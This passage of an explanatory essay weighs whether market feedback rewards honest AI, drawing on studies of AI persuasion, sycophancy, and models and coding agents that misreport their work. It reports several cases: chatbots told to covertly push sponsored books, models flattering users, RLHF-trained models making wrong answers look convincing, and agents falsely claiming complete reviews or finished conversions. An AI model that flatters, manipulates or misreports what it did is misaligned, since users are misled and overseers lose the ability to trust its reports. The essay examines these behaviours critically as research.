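Knowing about the subject helped a little. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more, a reduction of less than a quarter. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far the AI moved knowledgeable people in total. Those people may also have resisted human persuaders better.

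Participants' knowledge didn't help them much in spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought it had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. General knowledge of immigration policy, for example, probably isn't much use against a specific invented statistic. The oven maker has the same difficulty, because she knows ovens very well but doesn't know how many Poland buys in a year.

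Labels seem to have even less effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which telling readers that AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive. That is not so surprising, since a reader who finds an argument good has little reason to change her mind on learning that a machine wrote it. She may trust it more if she knows that machines are often well informed.

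#### Varying the listener

To test premises 1 and 2 together, an experimenter would have to make the persuader more capable while holding the listener fixed, and then do the reverse. Human listeners can't be scaled up this way, so *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis, used language models on both sides. One model argued for a propagandistic statement, and another played a sceptic with an invented background and reported its beliefs before and after. The models included four sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and each size played both roles. The largest had about eight times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) as the smallest.

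The design measures a gap between persuader and listener directly, but it can't show much about buyers, whatever the results. Roy used models as sceptics because of limited time and resources, assuming that a model trained on human writing will hold roughly human beliefs. Even if that is true, a small model isn't like a novice buyer. The novice with the customer lists and the programmer differ in whether they can read the code, but unlike a model, both have money at stake, colleagues to ask and memories of the last time the tool went wrong. Buyers would also need a different measure. This one records how far the sceptic's answers moved, so it doesn't distinguish a sceptic that accepted a sound argument from one that was fooled.

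### Persuasion in a purchase

All these experiments differ from the case of a buyer judging a product she has just used. They tested views on policy, while she is judging a report and may have no earlier opinion of it for the AI to overcome. The AI in the experiments was told to persuade, while the research tool may have no such instructions and still leave her with a better opinion of its work than it deserves. She can also reconsider later, when the trade association replies or the sales figures arrive.

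The closest evidence comes from a shopping experiment in early 2026. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Most participants did not know that the researchers had randomly designated one in five books as sponsored. Some used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, while others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

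| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search page and the neutral chatbot had little effect. The effect came from the instruction to promote. The labels made no statistically significant difference. Only 22% of participants said they noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books openly but without labels, and 15% did when it was instructed to hide the promotion.

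The transcripts suggest how it worked. The chatbot praised the sponsored books, but the conversations in which people chose one were mainly those where it added warnings to the other books or described them flatly. A shopper who was checking the chatbot's claims about the book she bought would have missed most of this, because the damage was in what it said about the others. (The researchers didn't control which techniques the chatbot used, so these are associations.)

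Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and the researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people. But the sponsored books were chosen at random from the titles that matched each participant's request, so they were probably about as good as the rest and people had no particular reason to give them up, which could also explain the result. A vendor that pays for promotion may well have a worse book to sell. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of participants who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade.

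The five models didn't differ significantly at promoting books. That is weak evidence against premise 1, since each model talked to only about 80 people in each version of the experiment, and the experiment could easily have missed a gap of less than about 15 points. All five models were also recent and fairly strong, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model from 2023 would have sold fewer sponsored books.

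The participants' opinion of the shopping tool is the closest evidence here to market feedback. People who used any of the chatbots, including those whom the chatbot was steering, were more satisfied than people who used the search page. But they were no more confident that the book suited them, and they didn't think they were more likely to read it. A company that judged its shopping assistant by customer satisfaction would have seen an improvement over its old search page, but the scores would not have shown whether customers had found better books.

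## Whether agreeable AI earns better ratings

Shoppers in the e-book experiment were happier with a chatbot than with a search page, even when the chatbot was steering them. An AI system can also please people without being good at selling, simply by agreeing with them. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support, is probably the easiest way for a system to influence a buyer's evaluation, as premise 3 requires. For the argument to hold, agreement must raise ratings, and more capable systems must either agree more or gain more by agreeing. The evidence on ratings is much better than the evidence on capability.

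### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in the journal *Science*, compared 11 AI models with people who were answering the same requests for advice. The models included GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The researchers used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from Reddit users or a professional columnist
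- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of which the forum had decided against the author
- 6,560 statements that mention harmful or dishonest acts, such as a plan to lie about having posted some documents

For each set, the researchers measured how often answers endorsed what the user had done, counting only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected it. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, while the models did so 87% of the time on average. The models sided with 51% of the forum posters whom the community had judged in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

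The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and press reports differ on whether this is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user. The Decoder's text says much the same, but its chart caption gives percentage points.

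The 49% is a gap in percentage points. An earlier preprint under the same title gives the counts for each model (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). If the models had endorsed users 49% more often than people did, their rate on the advice requests would be about 58%, but even the least agreeable model, Mistral 7B, reached 77%. On those requests, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. No relative figure can be calculated for the forum posts, because the researchers chose only posts where people had judged against the poster. Stanford, where most of the researchers work, applies the 49% to the advice requests and forum posts together, where the gaps are 48 and 51 points respectively (Stanford, 2026).

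Those rates leave out the majority of answers, which took no clear side. Counting every answer to the advice requests changes the picture:

| Answers to requests for advice | Endorsed the user | Objected | Took no clear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as people did, and objected only about a sixth as often. If the oven maker describes a bad plan to a chatbot, its failure to object may be a bigger risk than its praise. Most of the human answers were the most popular replies on Reddit, though, and their writers may be blunter than a friend or a paid consultant. Cheng and colleagues report that their result for the forum posts also holds when the baseline is judgements by paid online workers.

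### What agreement does to ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told it to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable or as unreasonable.

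Participants then answered questions on scales that ran up to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower their answers were in the live conversations when the AI agreed.

| Participants' answers | Change when the AI agreed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to apologise and make amends | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
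| Trust in its competence | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of the letters from those whose AI had criticised them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% from those whose AI had agreed with them.

The last row of the table matters most to a vendor, because the intention to come back is the closest measure here to a renewal. The gain of 0.61, about 13%, is modest and comes from a single conversation that was free for the participants. The experiment doesn't show whether people who say they would return actually do, or whether they would pay.

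The experiments also compared agreement with disapproval rather than with honest advice, which includes agreeing with people who are in the right. Suppose ten users describe a dispute and five are in the wrong. A sycophantic chatbot supports all ten, while an honest one supports five and criticises five. If each criticism lowers the quality rating by 0.46 points, the honest chatbot's average is only 0.23 points lower. The two chatbots' ratings would then differ less than those of a supportive and a critical answer, and the difference would shrink further if most users were in the right.

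The researchers asked for ambiguous disputes, so some participants in the live conversations may well have been in the right. A chatbot that condemned them regardless would have given those participants bad advice and deserved a lower rating. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and add that people often took neutral replies for approval. If so, a chatbot may get some of the reward for flattery just by avoiding the question.

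#### Whether people notice

Participants don't seem to have recognised the flattery. After the live conversations, they wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI. In the 2025 preprint, 7% of those who had talked to the agreeing version described it as objective, fair or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the disapproving one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because participants weren't asked to rate objectivity in that experiment, so the percentages count only people who happened to mention it.

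In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, participants were asked how objective they thought their adviser was. Agreement made participants surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, and these effects were larger among those who thought the adviser more objective. Half the participants were told that a person had written the reply, and the other half that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much.

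Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic answers affect even users who recognise the model as sycophantic. The experiment on who wrote the reply tested a weaker claim, since a reader can know she is talking to a machine without realising that it is flattering her. But the result suggests that scepticism about the source won't protect people much.

Flattery might also make people less careful. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three other experiments in which participants discussed political issues with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. The agreeing chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme. If the same happens with business plans, the oven maker will be less likely to check hers.

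### Pleasant manners and agreeable verdicts

Pleasantness can be part of a product's worth, so giving a higher rating for a kind tone doesn't mean the buyer has been swayed. But if the oven maker asks whether she was wrong to drop a supplier without notice, "You were right" is useful as a verdict only if the tool would have said "You were wrong" had that been true. Users don't always say whether they want a verdict or just someone to take their side, and a rating out of five doesn't record which they wanted.

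In one of the experiments, 804 participants each received a reply that either supported or criticised them, written either in a neutral, machine-like style or in the style of a close friend ("Hey there"). The table shows how much receiving a supportive rather than critical reply changed participants' answers in each style, calculated from the regression results in the preprint.

| Participants' answers | Effect of agreement, neutral style | Effect of agreement, friendly style |
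|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.26 |

In both styles, agreement made people much surer that they were in the right. But in the friendly style, people rated replies that criticised them nearly the same as replies that supported them. If this is right, a vendor could earn good ratings without flattering its customers, by telling them unwelcome things warmly. That would give some support to the view that markets reward honest products.

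It might not be right, however. After the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, only the difference in trust in integrity remained statistically significant, so the other differences could be due to chance. The live conversations also count against the idea, because the agreeing version of the AI got ratings about half a point higher even though the researchers had told both versions to be polite, respectful and empathic. Ordinary courtesy doesn't seem to make up for bad news, and it isn't clear that a close friend's manner would either when the conflict is the user's own.

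### Ratings of real conversations

Participants in experiments are paid to give their opinions, whereas users of a commercial chatbot mostly rate an answer when they feel like it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, collects such ratings as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used them to study conversations that could leave users worse at running their own lives.

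Software classified 1.5 million conversations without showing the researchers the raw text. It looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, hand a moral judgement over to the AI, or let it make a personal decision, such as what to write to a former partner. The most common severe cases, in which the user might come to believe something false, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In these, the risk usually came from the AI agreeing sycophantically and only rarely from it making things up.

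In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those that the software flagged as moderate or severe got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds. The share also depended on whether users had realised that something had gone wrong:

- When the conversation showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up was still above average.
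- When it showed that a user had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgement, the share was well below average. These conversations often contained regret, with users writing things like "it wasn't me" about messages the AI had drafted for them.

A user who sends her ex a message written by an AI may get an angry reply within the hour, and she can then give the chatbot a thumbs-down. A user who has come to believe that the police are secretly watching him gets no such feedback, and may thank the chatbot for revealing it. Users therefore seem to rate an AI lower for the harm they discover and higher for some of the harm they don't.

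The study can't show that the AI's behaviour caused the higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues didn't observe how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, and people who ask a chatbot to make their romantic decisions may already be more enthusiastic about chatbots. Some of the flagged conversations may also have helped the user, as when someone who writes badly asks for the exact wording of a difficult letter.

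The researchers also tested whether these preferences carry over into training. They wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement, and drew up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best one. The share of harmful picks changed little when it had more answers to choose from. So this reward model didn't favour such answers, as users seem to, but it didn't select against them either. Training directly on thumbs-up ratings would probably produce more harmful answers, as Williams and Carroll found with their simulated users.

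### Whether newer models flatter less

The evidence above concerns how much sycophancy raises ratings, but the argument holds only if sycophancy also grows as AI improves. The Cheng preprint allows a rough comparison because it tested older and newer models from the same company. The table shows the share of clear answers that endorsed the user.

| Older model → newer model | Requests for advice | Harmful acts |
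|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 91% → 91% | 67% → 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Scout | 91% → 94% | 57% → 70% |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral Small 24B | 77% → 90% | 24% → 40% |

The newer model was more agreeable in two of the three pairs. The exception was OpenAI's pair, which used the version of GPT-4o from before the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend. The tests also ran between March and August 2025, and the companies have released several more generations since.

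Even GPT-5's improvement on harmful acts is open to doubt. Endorsements fell from 14.5% of all answers with GPT-4o to 4.4% with GPT-5, but objections also fell, from 7.0% to 3.4%. The share of answers that took no clear side rose from 78% to 92%. People often read neutral replies as approval, so GPT-5's users may have felt nearly as well supported as GPT-4o's. Or GPT-5 may have given more practical help, which doesn't require a view on whether the user is right. The study's method can't distinguish these possibilities, since even its human annotators struggled to separate implied approval from neutrality.

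The evidence on Claude is also mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that the flagged conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though they still made up less than 10% of rated conversations. The increase was sharp around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. It was partly due to more people discussing personal matters, but it also occurred within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues don't report whether the gap in ratings grew too, because they pool the whole period when comparing thumbs-up rates.

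One of their explanations would matter for market feedback even if Claude's behaviour had not changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users give a thumbs-down because the code didn't run or the sum was wrong. A larger share of the remaining feedback then comes from conversations about relationships and beliefs, where users can't easily check the answer. The feedback would therefore become less informative as AI improves.

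The clearest evidence of a decline in sycophancy comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which studied conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). After Anthropic worked on the guidance training data for Claude Opus 4.7, that model's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too.

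This is a company's evaluation of its own product, and it compares only two versions. But if a developer can halve sycophancy from one version to the next, greater capability doesn't make flattery unavoidable. It depends on whether the developer tries to reduce it and is willing to give up any ratings it was earning.

#### Less flattery or better hidden flattery

A falling rate supports the optimists only if the classifier measures what misleads users. A system could imitate most of what the classifier looks for. Suppose the oven maker shows a chatbot her plan for Poland, and it tells her that her delivery budget is a little low and her logo needs work, then approves the plan. The chatbot has pushed back twice and sounds frank, but if the plan rests on a wrong market figure, it has still told her what she hoped to hear.

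In the live experiment, the agreeing AI also hardly ever asked participants to consider the other person's view of the dispute, while the disapproving AI asked much more often. This omission is hard for users to notice, and a classifier designed to detect excessive praise could miss it too.

A better test would have both sides of a dispute consult the same system. Suppose two business partners disagree about how to split their profits, and each separately asks a chatbot who is right. If it tells both of them that they are right, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't have to know which. Suppose this happens in 40 out of 100 disputes, and the developer then releases a version that the classifier rates as half as sycophantic. If the number of contradictions falls to 20, the improvement is real. If it stays at 40, the new version flatters people as much as the old one did, but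 in a way the classifier doesn't detect. The same test works on the oven maker's plan, which she could submit once as her own and once as a competitor's.

Developers could also ask users to rate the same advice again months later. If flattery has declined, the first rating should predict the second better, because fewer users would later learn they had been misled. This would work only for advice with visible consequences, like a message to an ex or a decision to enter Poland.

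The immediate ratings can't settle the question. If a new version is measurably less sycophantic and users like it just as much, its makers may have found a way to deliver bad news warmly, which the experiment with the friendly style suggests is possible. Or the system may still be telling users what they want to hear in a way that neither they nor the classifier recognise.

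## Whether users can tell when work only looks right

Nobody can say for certain whether the oven maker was wrong to drop her supplier, but much of what buyers pay for has a right answer, such as code that runs or a market figure that matches the records. Premise 3 also covers influence over what buyers believe went well, which a system can have by making poor work look good. Researchers who know the right answer can measure this influence by counting the mistakes people miss.

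### How approval can reward appearances

Suppose a developer trains a research tool to write market reports, and raters have ten minutes to approve or reject each one. That is enough time to notice when a table's total doesn't match its rows, so training rewards the tool for avoiding such errors. But checking a figure for Polish bakeries would take longer, so training rewards a plausible invented figure as much as the correct one. Inventing a figure is easier than finding it, so training may favour invention without anyone intending that.

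The tool can also avoid visible errors by getting its sums right or by leaving out the tables that would reveal its mistakes. Suppose 40 of every 100 reports contain an error before training. In 30 of them the error is easy to see, and raters catch nine out of ten. In the other 10, finding the error takes an outside source, and raters catch one in ten. Training then gets rid of 20 of the easy-to-see errors, either by correcting the sums or by leaving out the tables.

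| Out of 100 reports | Before training | Tool fixes 20 errors | Tool disguises 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong, easy to see | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, hard to see | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Raters approve | 72 | 90 | 88 |
| Wrong reports that raters approve | 12 of 40 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The approval figures of 90 and 88 hardly differ, although one tool is much better than the other. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right, rises in both cases, because fixing the easy errors leaves the hard ones. So a rising false positive rate doesn't prove that a tool has learned to mislead. To test for that, a researcher has to look only at the tasks that the tool got wrong both before and after training. On those tasks, the rate stays the same (10 of 20) for the tool that fixed its errors but rises from 30%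 to 70% for the tool that disguised them.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison with human evaluators. They trained small language models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, or to write a program that solves a puzzle. They knew which outputs were right because readers without a time limit had settled the answers to the questions, and each puzzle came with about 34 tests.

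Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer, enough to read perhaps a fifth of the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar answers, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, the researchers rewarded any that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

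| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. In the first, evaluators were wrong more often after training than if they had tossed a coin. Their overall approval rose by only 6 points while their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24, so they probably rejected more right answers too. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the mistakes themselves had become harder to see.

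The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote more varied tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

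Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On the questions, evaluators often chose "unsure", since the models had learned to pick the right answer but not to argue for it. A buyer comparing these models with those trained on the flawed rewards might well have preferred the worse ones.

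### What the critics found

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this experiment but began to doubt it when they reran the code, as they explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (word pieces), about a tenth of the average length. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions had no clear answer in the remaining text. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the passage.

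The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The critics then repaired the setup that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts, gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, reversing the original result. When they gave the newer model the cut passages, it learned little beyond guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. This suggests that the original result was fragile even with the faults left in.

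The critics reran only one of the three setups and had no human evaluators, so they can't say whether people would have found the repaired model's remaining mistakes harder to see. They didn't repeat the training for the programming task, where a smaller fault in the code had cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions. They argue that a model probably has to learn to fool its reward model before it can learn to fool people, which is plausible but doesn't replace a test with people.

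Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because evaluators with little time can't check long texts either. The critics answer that the paper never mentions these choices and that a company would treat them as serious bugs. The reward model's ignorance is fairly realistic for some products, since a rater who has never seen Polish trade figures is in much the same position as a reward model that has never seen the passage. Hiding the passage from the model being trained is harder to defend, because no developer would want a research tool that can't read its sources.

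The figures of 18 and 24 points are therefore not good estimates of what ordinary commercial training does. The ICLR Blogposts critique still says that training on human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that products trained on their users' feedback have already misled people. It doubts only that this experiment shows how often this happens when paid raters provide the feedback.

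The original and repaired runs suggest that approval teaches a model to be right when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, as in the repaired run. Neither condition held in the original run, where the model learned to sound right instead. A commercial tool may be in the same position on tasks that are near the limit of its ability and that its raters can't check. But all the models here were small by current standards, and neither team varied how capable they were, so the results don't show whether the problem grows with capability.

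### Agents that claim to have finished

Newer evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out long tasks, such as changing a program or reviewing a folder of documents, and then report what they did. Few buyers watch every step, so they often rely mainly on the agent's report to judge whether the work went well.

In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes how such reports misled him. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. Claude wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its summary, it called this an "additive approach". When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it admitted that it hadn't.

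Greenblatt thinks AI is improving faster at making its work seem good than at making it good, especially on work that is hard to check. Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but the first AI's confident write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer too. He mainly blames the models' training and doesn't think they are plotting.

This is one person's experience, and he acknowledges that it is unusual. He gives agents very difficult tasks, often without supervision for long periods, and he expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He mostly used Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two versions of one company's model, and found them hard to compare because his work had changed by the time the newer one came out.

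Several readers disagreed in the comments or played down the problem. One who works at an AI company replied that current systems don't strategically cover up their mistakes and will generally admit them if asked. Greenblatt agreed that they generally admit mistakes but was less sure that they don't strategically cover them up. The admissions help buyers, since asking takes little effort, but buyers have to suspect a gap before they ask about it. Another commenter said that employees in large organisations also try to look more competent than they are, and that AI might be easier to correct.

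A third commenter argued that hard-to-check work can often be checked later, and that developers could train models on those later results, such as whether a strategy memo's predictions came true. This works only where the consequences become visible, as does asking users to rate advice again after some months.

#### How often it happens

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the record of what each agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. An agent can do good work and still describe one part of it wrongly, so this doesn't mean that 37% of the jobs failed.

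The researchers also collected cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem. Overstated success was the most common problem, accounting for 69% of the claims they classified. In one case, an agent said it had repaired a database. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the agent's code had thrown away every instruction meant to fix them.

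On average, sorting out such a problem took 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other conversations. Users do object to the false reports they catch, but the study can't show how many they never noticed.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models folders of files to review, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. Every folder was small enough for the model to read completely, and a model got credit for a file if it had seen one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient test, the agents skipped at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 runs. They disclosed the gap in only about a fifth of the runs with skipped files, and in the rest they didn't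 mention it or falsely claimed a complete review.

The table shows what happened in 100 runs for each of five models.

| Model | Opened every file | Skipped files and said so | Skipped files and didn't say so | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
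| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Across all 12 models, agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, more than half of the claims of a complete review would be false, so a buyer who read "I reviewed all the files" would have learned very little about whether it was true. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything.

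### Whether false reports are becoming rarer

Companies report that their newer models are more honest about their work. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety document published with the model in May 2026, that this version is much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* gives the company's figure as about four times less likely than Opus 4.7. besthub.dev's *Claude Opus 4.8 Hits Two 0% Honesty Scores in Just 41 Days*, a less authoritative source, describes a company test of how often models invent answers when their data is faulty, with rates of 40% for Opus 4.5, 25% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8.

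A fourfold improvement in one version would be large, but these are companies' tests of their own products. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family of models as the system they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.8 sometimes reasons about how its outputs will be graded, though the company thought this had only modest effects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

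The outside test gives some reason for that caution. Opus 5 came out after Opus 4.8, but it still falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 runs. The tasks were different, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but progress on reporting flawed code may not carry over to reporting unread files. Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, compared with 3 of 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rival models of the same period differed this much, so candour probably depends a good deal on how developers train them. Smyth and colleagues tested no earlier versions, so their results can't show a trend.

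Evidence from real use seems to point the other way. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of more than 20,000 coding sessions, in which agents' inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems that developers raised. But that share can grow even as inaccurate reports become less common. If agents used to cause ten problems per hundred sessions, two of them inaccurate reports, and now cause four, one of them an inaccurate report, the share has risen from 20% to 25% while the number of inaccurate reports has halved.

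Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He thought it very likely to persist where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work, because he expected commercial pressure to fix the easily noticed versions of the problem and doubted it would fix the others.

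### How sure people feel

Buyers might still be safe if they knew how far to trust an AI's work. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the AI's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Wording that reflected the model's uncertainty reduced this overconfidence. A developer could adopt such wording, but its product would then sound less certain.

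The timed evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes after the AI was trained. Those who judged answers to questions marked more of the wrong ones as right with 100% confidence. Those who judged programs mostly moved to 75%, perhaps because they knew the puzzles were hard. Knowing that a task is hard may protect buyers a little, which is a reason to worry more about AI work that looks routine.

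People can also be wrong about their own results. In a 2025 trial by METR, which measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced developers believed afterwards that AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer. METR said in 2026 that developers were probably faster with AI by then, but that its newer data were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

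### Rarer errors that are harder to spot

Better AI makes fewer mistakes, which helps the buyer, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to see. What slips past her is

missed errors = errors × (1 − share she spots)

Suppose the oven maker gives three successive versions of a tool the same 100 tasks. The numbers are invented.

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
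| Errors in 100 tasks | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Share she spots | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Errors she sees | 14 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Errors she misses | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |

The second version makes half as many errors as the first, but the user misses just as many. By the third version, the errors she sees have fallen by a factor of 28, but the errors she misses have fallen by only a quarter. If she judges the tool by the errors she sees, she will think it has improved far more than it has. She may then check less, which would lower the share she spots even further.

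She missed 30% of the first version's errors and can't miss more than 100%, so errors becoming harder to spot can multiply the number she misses by at most 3.3. Once the tool makes fewer than 6 errors in 100 tasks, fewer get past her than at the start, even if she catches none. On a fixed set of tasks, a tool that keeps improving will therefore eventually leave her with fewer missed errors.

A user who spots some of a tool's errors can still choose the worse product. Suppose one tool makes 5 errors, of which she spots 40%, and a rival makes 8, of which she spots 10%. On average, she sees two errors from the first and fewer than one from the second, so she renews the second and misses about seven errors instead of three.

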